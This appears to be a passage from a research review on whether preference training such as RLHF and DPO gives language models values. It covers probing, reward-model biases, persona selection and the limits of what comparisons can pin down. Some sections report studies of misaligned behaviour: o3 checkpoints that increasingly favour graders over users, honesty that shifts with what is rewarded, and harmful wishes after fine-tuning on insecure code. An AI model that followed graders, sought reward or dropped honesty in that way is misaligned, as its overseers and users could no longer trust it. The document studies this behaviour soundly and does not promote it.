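An experiment by Pukdee and colleagues fits this argument. They froze Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized language model, and trained only a linear layer on 10,000 preference pairs. They tested it on general-purpose comparisons labeled by a separate reward model. A layer trained on general-purpose pairs agreed with 82% of the labels, and layers trained on two datasets that emphasize safety agreed with 74% and 75%. This is impressive for so small an addition, but the frozen model had already been through instruction training, so pretraining may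 not fully account for the agreement. The reward model that supplied the labels may also have weaknesses of its own.

*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* avoids the first problem by using embeddings from models, such as GPT-3, that were not fine-tuned for the task. Its simplest test used the direction along which the embeddings varied most, and needed labels only to decide which end meant greater wellbeing. For some models, this direction predicted human judgments about as well as BERT, an earlier language model, did after fine-tuning on the task.

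Two studies found similar evidence for moral concepts. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined seven base models for the five categories of psychology's moral foundations theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. All seven models had a separable direction for each category, and later training rearranged these directions but did not create them. However, the threshold was low, since a direction could pass with a score just above 0.55 when guessing earns 0.5. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a separate probe for each of six moral categories and compared the directions they found using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. The average was 0.26, versus 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The models therefore had distinct but related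 moral concepts instead of one general detector of moral language, and this structure appeared early in pretraining.

These concepts may still differ from people's. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) uses 251,334 crowd-sourced judgments of everyday situations to describe how strongly people place an act in each moral category. For example, they see wanting to hear a recording of someone dying as a typical case of degradation. The paper finds that language models preserve this categorization only weakly. This is compatible with the probing results, since a direction can separate harmful acts from harmless ones without correctly ranking the harmful ones by severity. But a reward model has to get the degrees right too, because training pushes the policy toward the highest scores.

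Pretraining also gives a model concepts of length, politeness and confidence, and annotators' choices may fit those as well. Pretraining explains how a reward model could learn a value from so few labels, but it doesn't ensure that the model learns honesty rather than one of these other concepts.

### Why a preference might not be a value

Critics reply that even if a reward model recovers the annotators' utility perfectly, it still has not learned their values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) develop this objection most fully in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*.

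Formally, a preference is only an ordering of two options. One can read it as a tendency to choose one of them, as liking it more, or as a considered judgment that it is better. Philosophers call such a concept thin because it conveys that something is better without conveying how. Honesty, health and helpfulness are thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate. Calling a doctor honest, for example, describes how the doctor behaves and also praises that behavior. Since a utility only represents preferences, it is as thin as they are.

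The next premise is that people construct their preferences from reasons that involve thick concepts. One patient might prefer the doctor who explains because understanding the treatment lets them take part in decisions about it. Another might be lonely and enjoy the conversation, and a third might be giving in to a relative who insists on that doctor. If all three choose this doctor 73% of the time, the model assigns them the same difference in utility, but they would respond differently to a new pair of doctors.

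| Reason for preferring the doctor who explains | Difference in utility | Likely choice between a clear five-minute explanation and a vague, friendly half hour |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to understand the treatment | 1.0 | The clear five minutes |
| Enjoys the company | 1.0 | The friendly half hour |
| Gives in to a relative | 1.0 | Whichever the relative favors |

The utility records which doctor the patient tends to choose and how consistently, but not why. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that without the reasons, nobody is likely to predict how preferences extend to new options in ways people would endorse.

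One could include the reasons in the utility function as features, with one weight for clarity, another for company and so on. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much merit in this but doubt that it is enough. They argue that applying a concept such as helpfulness requires working out what someone was trying to achieve and whether an action contributed to it, which takes more than reading off a feature like the number of minutes. This is a serious problem for a short, hand-written list of features, but less so for a reward model built on a large language model, which might do that kind of computation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves suggest that language models may approximate the meaning of many evaluative concepts by imitating human text, though they think the models remain limited in combining concepts.

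Their other argument against features is harder to answer. Utilities are numbers, so they imply that any two options are equally good or one is better. Some philosophers hold that values can be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them. Suppose the patient now needs surgery. One surgeon explains everything, and another says little but loses fewer patients. The patient may be unable to rank them without considering them equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly shorter wait for one would decide the choice, but it may not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap and cite experiments in which people show one.

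A comparison dataset hides the gap if annotators have to choose. When their choices between the two surgeons split evenly, the Bradley-Terry model gives the surgeons equal scores, so a slightly shorter wait puts one ahead. A policy trained on those scores would treat the wait as decisive. Pretraining does not solve this problem, because even if a model represents both values accurately, a single score still has to put the surgeons in some order.

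Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead model a human decision in three steps. The person judges the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other where possible, and then decides. They consider reward learning suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to make such trade-offs. For other tasks, they want AI systems to follow standards that suit their role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on.

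### Thick models of value

The relative in the table illustrates a different complaint from *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which argues that preferences mix values with impulses, social pressure, addiction and passing fashions. Someone who puts career before relationships looks the same in the data whether they are ambitious or pressured by others. Economists have tried to filter out these other influences, for example by excluding choices made under addiction or by asking what people would choose with full information. But preferences can't determine what counts as addiction or full information, so somebody has to decide.

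Edelman and colleagues propose thick models of value, which restrict what can count as a value and record how values support one another. Such a model could represent that the patient wants an explanation *because* it makes informed consent possible. One existing method is to interview people about a difficult choice and ask what they would pay attention to in making it. Only criteria that are not merely a means to something else count as values. By that test, the patient's concern for understanding might qualify, but the wish to placate a relative probably would not. The proposal is hard to assess as an alternative to preference learning because, as its proponents acknowledge, it is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations.

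The assumption these critics attack is common in AI alignment research. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% used some form of utility maximization. They classed 66% of the papers as having a thin conception of value and 3% as having a thick one.

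Every paper in the sample cites at least one of four influential works, including the InstructGPT paper, and most of the four are about learning from human preferences, so we should expect the sample to use preferences heavily. The reviewers also agreed only 53% of the time on whether a paper's conception was thin or thick. That makes the 66% and 3% figures unreliable, and it suggests that even the people who wrote the scoring rubric find the distinction hard to apply. The review is better evidence that researchers rarely defend the step from preferences to values than that the step is wrong.

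### Preferences as evidence of values

A defender of the value-learning view can grant that preferences are not values and still treat them as evidence of values, as a fever is evidence of an infection. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a patient wants to understand the treatment and that the patient wants company. The observer can get evidence from choices between a short, clear consultation and a long, vague one. If a patient who wants to understand picks the clear one 80% of the time, and a patient who wants company does so 20% of the time, each such pick multiplies the odds in favor of understanding by four, and after three picks the odds are 64 to 1. Choices between a long, clear consultation and a short, vague one wouldn't help, because both kinds of patient would choose the first.

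A set of comparisons can therefore distinguish reasons that a single comparison cannot. Edelman and colleagues anticipate this reply. They note that there are infinitely many comparisons one could ask about, and that someone must already understand integrity to know which ones would reveal it. They conclude that preference methods depend on an outside theory of value. That seems right, but the defender can accept it, because a pretrained model may supply the candidate concepts and a developer can choose pairs that distinguish between them. However, developers usually collect pairs by sampling responses from models, and in those pairs the clearer answer may also be the longer one.

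Developers can also collect comparisons under written principles. They can ask which consultation leaves the patient better able to decide about the treatment, rather than just which is better. The question then includes part of the reason for the preference, which a bare comparison omits. If annotators answer separate questions about clarity and safety, the developer can train a separate score for each and leave the two unranked where they conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend using multiple scores to keep hard choices visible. A policy could then explain the trade-off between the two surgeons and leave the decision to the patient. *From Weights to Words* (2026) goes further by asking people for feedback in ordinary language and limiting the preference model to a few dimensions that people can interpret.

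Written principles narrow the range of reasons behind a choice, but interpreting them still takes judgment. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a student who asks an AI system for the answers to a take-home exam. An instruction to be helpful could justify giving the answers, refusing, or explaining only the ideas.

In an experiment from Anthropic, researchers trained two copies of a model on documents discussing different specifications of how it should behave. One specification explained a set of cheese preferences by affordability, and the other explained them by pro-American values. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese preferences, and each copy generalized towards the value in its own specification. This supports the idea that text can supply the reasons that preferences lack. It also supports the critics, since the preference data was identical and could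 not alone have determined which value each copy learned.

These objections refute the claim that a person's utility simply is that person's values. They leave open a weaker claim, that a reward model can learn to follow a value if its base model represents that value, annotators' choices depend on it, and the comparisons include enough cases in which the value and its rivals favor different responses. A reward model trained on the patient's choices could then recognize a clear explanation from a doctor it had no data on. It would still have no record of why the patient wants clear explanations, and it would rank the two surgeons even if the patient could not.

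## The view that preference training selects what a model already has

A pretrained language model can write honest or evasive answers, and curt or rambling ones. On the third view, preference training mostly changes how often it writes each kind. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning have already formed the model's dispositions (its tendencies to respond in particular ways), and the preference pairs strengthen some of these and weaken others. This is a stronger claim than saying that pretraining supplies concepts, because a model can represent honesty without tending to answer honestly.

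The formula for the best policy can make a response common even if the reference model almost never writes it. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that depends on the reward. This seems to favor the selection view, because a response with zero probability would stay at zero. But a language model gives every response some probability, so the formula excludes nothing. Suppose the reference model writes one answer half the time and another once in a million times. The best policy writes them equally often if the rare answer's reward is higher by β × log 500,000, or 13.1β. With β = 0.1 that is a difference of 1.3, not much more than the 0.8 in the earlier example.

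In principle, then, preference training could turn almost any model into almost any other, but RLHF may never find a rare answer because the reward model can score only the responses the policy generates. Researchers have to measure how far real training moves a model.

### What reward reinforces

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. When an action earns reward, the training algorithm adjusts the network to take similar actions more often in similar situations. This account differs from how people often describe reinforcement learning, as teaching a system to want reward.

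Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. While the robot does this, its network is running something like "if there is trash in view, grab it", and the button press strengthens that rule. The robot may later learn that the button updates its network. But training has strengthened its computations about trash, and none about the button, so it has no particular reason to press the button.

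Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that reliably comes with it. If the goal in a training environment is the only red object, a system that heads for red things gets as much reward as one that pursues the goal. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but most people care about other things.

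The argument covers proximal policy optimization (PPO), the type of algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, but Turner had not analyzed what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model. Applied there, it leads almost directly to the selection view. A policy might produce an answer that earns a high reward by continuing the text as a careful expert would, or produce the same answer by imitating a confident salesman. The reward is identical, but training strengthens whichever way of answering the policy used. So even a reward model that measured honesty perfectly would not guarantee a policy that values honesty.

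But pretraining also teaches a language model about rewards and graders, so later training could strengthen computations about those too. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, graders reward a compact way of writing loops in Python, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, wants ordinary loops. The other set reverses the two preferences. They measured how much the model follows graders over the other authority by how much the two copies' code differs in the direction the graders favor.

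The team applied this test to successive checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The gap in the graders' favor tended to grow during the run, while gaps between other authorities stayed small. In a test where finishing a task meant breaking a promise, the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on which behavior the documents described as rewarded. The early checkpoint's honesty depended on this much less.

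The run targeted capabilities, so the result isn't evidence about preference data. It also doesn't refute Turner, since a model may follow graders as a means to something else. But reinforcement made a weak tendency strong, and describing that as selecting what the model "already has" understates the change.

### Selecting a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by Anthropic researchers, proposes a more specific version of the selection view. It starts from the fact that predicting text requires predicting the people in it. In a story, a woman might ask a friend to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story, a model has to represent what each of them wants. Pretraining therefore produces a model that can write as many characters. Later training refines one of these, the helpful "Assistant" whose lines the model writes in a chat.

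On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is, and training makes the Assistant more like a character who would respond to the prompt that way. This explains some otherwise puzzling results. For example, researchers found that a model fine-tuned to write code with security holes also began to express a wish to harm people. The code contained nothing about harming anyone, but a programmer who plants security holes unasked is probably malicious. Training on the same code no longer had this broad effect when the prompts openly requested insecure code, because a well-meaning assistant might write it on request.

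Evidence from inside the models supports this view. Marks and colleagues cite work on GPT-4o that found a feature that became more active after fine-tuning of this kind. Amplifying the feature increased the bad behavior, and suppressing the feature reduced it. The feature also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text, so fine-tuning seems to have drawn on something the model already had. Marks and colleagues caution that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would find the inherited ones more often.

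In the strictest version of the idea, fine-tuning only updates the model's estimate of which character is speaking. Marks and colleagues think this is too strong, and one of their experiments suggests why. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message offering one of two tasks depending on a coin flip, and cut the message off just before the result. Heads meant a dice problem, which the model usually favors, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The pretrained model behind it typically gave the two outcomes about even odds. If training had changed only the Assistant's character, the fine-tuned model should have done the same, because the coin flip was in the user's message.

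Evidence on whether training can add new abilities is also mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining, and another in which small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire skills from scratch.

Most of this evidence comes from fine-tuning on example responses, so it bears on preference pairs only indirectly. It also brings the selection view closer to the value-learning view. An honest character is honest about medicine, software and condolences, so selecting one through preference pairs would count as value learning. The policy would generalize just as widely if the pairs selected a flatterer, but it would flatter users instead of being honest with them.

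### Scoring every one-word answer

Reward models also start from pretrained models, so they may inherit dispositions from them. Ordinary tests can miss these because they use only responses that somebody thought to include. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced exhaustive token search, which removes this limit for very short answers. The researchers asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", had the reward model score every token (a word, piece of a word or symbol) in its fixed vocabulary as the complete answer, and sorted the results. That took about 128,000 scores for each reward model built on Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 for each one built on Google's Gemma 2.

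They did this for ten openly available reward models that ranked high on RewardBench. Two models from the same developer gave noticeably different results. The one built on Gemma ranked "LOVE" first, with "wonder" and "hope" near the top. The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first and also scored "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based one gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code.

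Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the team controlled for how positive each word is, this was still clear in five of the ten models on the "greatest thing" question and in eight on a "worst thing" question. Pretraining teaches a model to give common words a higher probability, so some of that tendency may have carried over into the rewards.

Christian and colleagues compared the scores with human judgments from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two things, people or concepts and pick the one they rank higher. The data contained 1.8 million choices by 12,515 users among roughly 7,500 items. The researchers adapted their question to suit these items and measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau between a reward model and the human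 ranking was 0.29, which means they agreed on about 65% of pairs. Reward models agreed with each other on about 78%.

| Item | Human rank | Average reward model rank |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Technology | 47.5 | 633.5 |
| Sex | 69.5 | 2,022.5 |
| Black people | about 203 | 6,591 |

The comparison has weaknesses, since the site's users are not a representative sample and they saw pictures. They also ranked gravity seventh, which suggests that many were judging importance rather than what they valued most. That could explain the gap for "Universe", but it is unlikely to explain the one for "Black people". Christian and colleagues suspect that names of minority groups appear disproportionately in responses that annotators rejected as unsafe, so the reward models learned to give the names themselves lower scores. If so, the models learned a shortcut from preference data, as the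 classification view predicts. For the selection view to explain the gap, the same pattern would have to appear in the base models.

### Love, freedom and the base model

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" could have been peculiar to one question. The 2025 study found that reward models with the same base model tended to rank tokens similarly, and sharing a base model on its own accounted for about 27% of the variation in how similar two rankings were. But closeness on the RewardBench leaderboard accounted for much more, and the largest Gemma-based models were also near the top of the leaderboard, which made the two effects hard to separate.

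Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, followed this up by testing ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. They wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, varying phrases such as "greatest" and "of all time". They looked at how the models ranked words from two lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. The "Big Two" list covers agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "family"). The second edition of the Moral Foundations Dictionary covers the five categories of moral foundations theory.

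On questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On questions about the worst thing, both differences reversed. The differences are real, but the groups overlap heavily. Their averages lay 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations apart, so with bell-shaped distributions, a random result from the higher group would beat one from the lower group about 61% of the time. On average, the Gemma-based models' ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models' top ten included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, so even they favored communion there.

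The moral foundations results are less clear. For the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. If these differences reflected values, they should reverse when the question is about the worst thing. The difference reversed for care, but for authority, loyalty and sanctity the same group of models ranked the words higher for both kinds of question. That looks more like a bias toward certain words than a difference in values.

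Christian and colleagues then looked for the agency and communion difference in language models of the kind developers build reward models from. They compared the probabilities that small Gemma and Llama models gave to 82 nouns as answers, and found the same pattern in both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions that had only been pretrained.

They also asked what reward would turn the instruction-tuned Gemma model into its Llama counterpart. As with DPO's implicit reward, the answer is the logarithm of one model's probability for a word divided by the other's. Used directly, this gives enormous values to junk that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

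score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is Gemma's probability for the word and q is Llama's. If p is 0.30 and q is 0.05, the score is −0.31. If p is one in a trillion and q is one in a billion, as for a stray code fragment, the unweighted value is 6.9, but the score is practically zero. Out of 85,517 shared tokens, "Freedom" came first and "Love" came second to last, just ahead of a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families, and the gap generally widened with model size.

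To test how much preference data it would take to remove the difference, the team trained new reward models from a Gemma and a Llama model with identical settings and data. On about 77,000 preference pairs, the two models became more alike at first, as the Gemma-based one came to score words like "choice" higher and the Llama-based one came to score "marriages" and "families" higher. But they stopped converging about a third of the way through training, and a gap remained. In runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset, the gap was smaller with more data, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs to narrow it substantially.

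A third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, leaned even further toward communion than Gemma. Its gap with Llama was harder to close and persisted at the largest amount of data. Another developer's pair of reward models still showed a marked gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text and may have preserved its leanings too.

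These results are good evidence that identical preference data can produce different reward models, and that some of the difference comes from pretraining. They are weaker evidence of how hard it is to change an inherited leaning on purpose, because the pairs came from general-purpose datasets not designed to teach anything about love or freedom. Most of the 100,000 comparisons were therefore irrelevant to those values. The team also trained only small matrices added to the network, a method that uses little compute but may limit how much a model changes. A few thousand pairs in which the two values conflicted might have shifted the leaning more.

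One-word answers are also an unrepresentative sample of behavior. Annotators almost never compare them, so the reward models were scoring responses quite unlike their training data. Inherited leanings can affect scores most on such unfamiliar responses. In the 2025 study, the team used an optimization method to search for longer high-scoring answers. The results included some familiar themes, such as "authentic Love", but in strings of ungrammatical text and emojis that no ordinary policy would produce. It is still unknown whether a Llama-based reward model would favor independence over family in a page of advice to a student leaving home.

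### Stances before and after preference training

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) studies longer answers, following language models through each stage of training. The researchers collected 550 questions on 11 disputed topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" At regular points in training, they had the model answer each question five times and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral toward the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with 92%. The paper defines a model's "value" on a topic as its average probability of taking each stance. This is narrower than what this report means by a value, since people with the same values can disagree about immigration policy.

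Supervised fine-tuning changed these stances quickly. When the team fine-tuned a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a dataset of machine-written instructions and answers, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. The models had picked up the stances of their examples: 72.3% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

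Bhatia and colleagues then applied three kinds of preference training to the fine-tuned models: PPO with a reward model, DPO, and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model and aims for a fixed margin between the chosen and rejected responses. They report minimal or no change from training on two widely used preference datasets. They attribute this to the data, in which the two responses usually took similar stances and differed mainly in things like length, tone and style.

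To test the explanation, they built a dataset in which the responses differed sharply in stance. A larger model wrote one supportive and one opposed answer to each of 9,453 prompts. In some runs they marked the supportive answer as chosen, and in others the opposed one. The table shows how much the probability of a supportive answer changed.

| Method | Immigration, ordinary pairs | Climate action, ordinary pairs | Immigration, synthetic pairs favoring support |
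|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.11 | +0.20 | 0.00 |
| DPO | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.53 |
| SimPO | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.15 |

The DPO results fit this explanation well. On ordinary pairs, DPO made neutral answers less common but hardly changed support. On synthetic pairs, it changed support greatly. When the synthetic pairs favored opposition, which the fine-tuned model rarely expressed, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward it. This is expected if dispositions a model already has are easier to strengthen than rare ones.

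The results for the other two methods, PPO and SimPO, fit less well. A 0.27 rise in support for climate action is more than "minimal", and SimPO with ordinary pairs had a larger effect on immigration than Alpaca did. Neither PPO nor SimPO moved support on immigration further with the synthetic pairs than with the ordinary ones. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's result to its penalty for moving away from the reference model, and they found larger shifts when they weakened the penalty. They also ran DPO with a learning rate 20 times as high as the others', so it is hard to say how much of the contrast is due to the methods themselves.

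Even so, DPO's result rules out the strongest form of the selection view. Preference training can change a model's stances a great deal when the pairs differ in stance. Earlier training determines what the pairs don't distinguish, as in Anthropic's experiment with cheese preferences.

Some evidence suggests that supervised fine-tuning has a similar influence in commercial models. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On tests of ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating at programming tasks, these models behaved much like the finished products, which had gone through further stages such as reinforcement learning. The researchers were surprised, and warned against assuming the same of other companies' models. In follow-up work, Google DeepMind found that removing examples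 of an unwanted trait from the fine-tuning data often failed to remove the trait, so it isn't clear how these examples affect behavior.

Values that a model learns in supervised fine-tuning may still come from preference learning, because the model may be copying the answers of another model that was trained on preferences. The answers in WildChat, for example, came largely from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and Bhatia and colleagues trace the dataset's neutrality to GPT-3.5's tendency not to take sides.

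## What comparisons can and cannot pin down

The value-learning view requires comparisons to contain enough information to single out a value, and the classification view predicts that they often won't. Part of this dispute can be settled mathematically, by working out which scoring rules would fit the data equally well even if a developer had unlimited comparisons and trained the model perfectly.

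### Cues that always agree

Suppose every training pair contains a correct and an incorrect answer, the correct one is always longer, and annotators pick it 75% of the time. A reward model might score each answer by adding a weight for being correct and a weight for being longer. The loss is lowest when the two weights add up to log 3 ≈ 1.10, however the model divides that total between them. The division affects the model's predictions only for pairs missing from the data, such as those where the correct answer is shorter.

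| Weight on correctness | Weight on length | Chance of preferring a long correct answer to a short wrong one | Chance of preferring a short correct answer to a long wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.10 | −1.00 | 75% | 96% |
| 1.10 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 75% | 50% |
| 0 | 1.10 | 75% | 25% |

More data of the same kind would not help. In the earlier example where training gave length no weight, the correct answer was longer in 70% of pairs, and the other 30% made it possible to distinguish correctness from length.

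The split between length and correctness then depends on something other than the data. If training starts with both weights at zero, each grows in proportion to how strongly the network represents its cue. With equal strengths, the model splits the weight evenly. If the network represents length twice as strongly, length's weight grows twice as fast and each unit of it adds twice as much to the score, so length contributes 0.88 and correctness 0.22. The model would then give a long wrong answer a 66% chance of beating a short correct one. Those strengths come largely from pretraining, so here the selection view explains a split that the comparisons leave open.

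### What unlimited comparisons leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which reward functions remain indistinguishable under several kinds of data, even with an infinite amount. They call a reward function partially identifiable if others fit the data just as well. This ambiguity is a problem only if those reward functions would lead to different results when the developer uses them.

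For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the scores, which can shift independently for each prompt. This doesn't affect the policy, which only chooses among answers to the same prompt. However, the scores can't be used to judge whether a recipe is better than a piece of code. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that such comparisons across domains have no grounding if annotators only compared responses within a single domain.

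Comparisons leave more of the reward function undetermined when a task has several steps. For example, a reward function could give a robot five extra points for entering the kitchen and take five away when it leaves. Comparisons of complete runs that start and end outside the kitchen would not reveal this, because the points cancel (if later rewards count for less, the amounts must be adjusted). These extra rewards and penalties also would not change which behavior is best.

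Skalse and colleagues also find that perfectly consistent annotators reveal less about the values of answers than noisy ones do. If annotators pick A over B 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model implies that A's value is 1.0 higher. If they pick A every time, A's value could be higher by any amount, and the amount matters when results are uncertain. Suppose one policy writes an excellent answer half the time and a useless one otherwise, while another always writes a decent answer. If an excellent answer is worth 10 and a useless one 0, the first policy averages 5. The second policy is better if a decent answer is worth 9 and worse if it is worth 1. A perfectly consistent annotator ranks the three answers the same way in both cases, so the rankings can't show which policy is better.

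Noise in annotators' choices reveals how much better one response is than another only if the noise has the form the model assumes. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give the example of fixing an obvious spelling mistake and replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Annotators would choose the improved response almost every time in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important.

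More serious ambiguity appears when circumstances change. Comparisons don't determine the reward for events that cannot happen in the training environment, and data on how people act determine even less. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal chance, and people behave as if the action were worth 2. X and Y might each be worth 2, or X might be worth 100 and Y −96. If the action always leads to Y in a new environment, the old data don't determine whether to take it. Comparisons of complete episodes avoid this problem because the annotator sees which outcome occurred. But someone comparing two chatbot answers usually sees the advice and not its results.

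### Raters who want different things

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. The most obvious example is who is judging.

Suppose 60% of raters value response A at 1 and response B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. If everyone picks the response they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model scores it higher by log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. But A's average value is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and B's is 0.4 × 10 = 4.0. If the second group valued B at 1 instead of 10, the comparisons would be identical, but A would have the higher average, 0.6 to 0.4. No method can identify the response with the higher average in both cases from the comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this difficulty is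 general and that unlimited comparisons don't remove it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which slightly improves its answers for most users but badly hurts the students who needed the information. Average utility isn't always the better standard, though. The researchers warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

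A standard reward model learns from such a group the ranking given by the Borda count, a voting rule. When annotators compare randomly chosen pairs, the rule ranks each response by its average chance of being preferred to another. This ranking matches the ranking by average utility if hidden differences add the same kind of random noise to every response, but the two can differ if people disagree much more about some responses than others. Voters can also gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda count, so annotators who care about the result may have a reason to do so.

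Some randomness in people's choices would help in the example of A and B. If the raters followed the Bradley-Terry formula, the first group would pick A only 73% of the time and the second would pick B almost every time, so B would win 56% of comparisons overall. But the randomness stops helping as the stakes rise. If every value were ten times as large, each group would be nearly unanimous and A would win 60% of comparisons again, even though its average value would be 6 and B's would be 40.

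Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad this can get when each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model. They put utilities between 0 and 1, and a parameter β sets how reliably people choose what they value more. At β = 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time. At this β, if each person makes only one comparison, every training method has some population for which the best policy would give about 2.5 times as much average utility as the trained one. The worst-case gaps for RLHF and DPO are larger, and can grow exponentially with β when the policy has to stay close to the reference model. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats head to head, achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee. Real populations may be much easier than these worst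 cases.

A 60–40 split does not show that people want different things, because they may have been nearly indifferent and had to pick something. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether such disagreement reflects lasting differences, forced choices, or both. Some answers may not express a preference at all. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators from the data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority's judgment of what was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

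A reward model can at least detect disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to predict a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. They used an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, but the models' training data didn't include which standard applied to each pair. They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25.1% of these prompts. A model that scored responses by the low end of its predicted range did so on 13.4%, and its accuracy on helpfulness was only slightly lower, at 66.2% compared with 68.2%. This method exposes conflict between standards, but it doesn't determine how much weight each standard deserves.

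### Judging the decision instead of the reward

Even one person with stable preferences may judge behavior by a different standard from the one the algorithm is built on. In tasks with several steps, researchers usually assume that people compare clips of behavior by adding up the reward in each. For example, suppose a robot loses one point per step. In one clip it moves two steps toward its goal, and in another it moves two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, but most people would prefer the first.

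*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) explains such preferences by regret, which is how much worse the behavior is than the best available. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4, because the robot wastes two steps and needs two more to get back. If people judge by regret, the standard training procedure learns an approximation of the *optimal advantage function*. An action's optimal advantage is the value of taking it and then acting as well as possible, minus the value of acting as well as possible from the start. The best action has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative one.

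Suppose an assistant receives an ambiguous request. It can ask what the user means, which is worth nothing by itself but leads to an answer worth 10. Or it can guess, which produces an answer worth 6 on average and ends the conversation.

| First response | Immediate reward | Value if the user replies | Optimal advantage | Value if nobody replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Guess | 6 | 6 | −4 | 6 |

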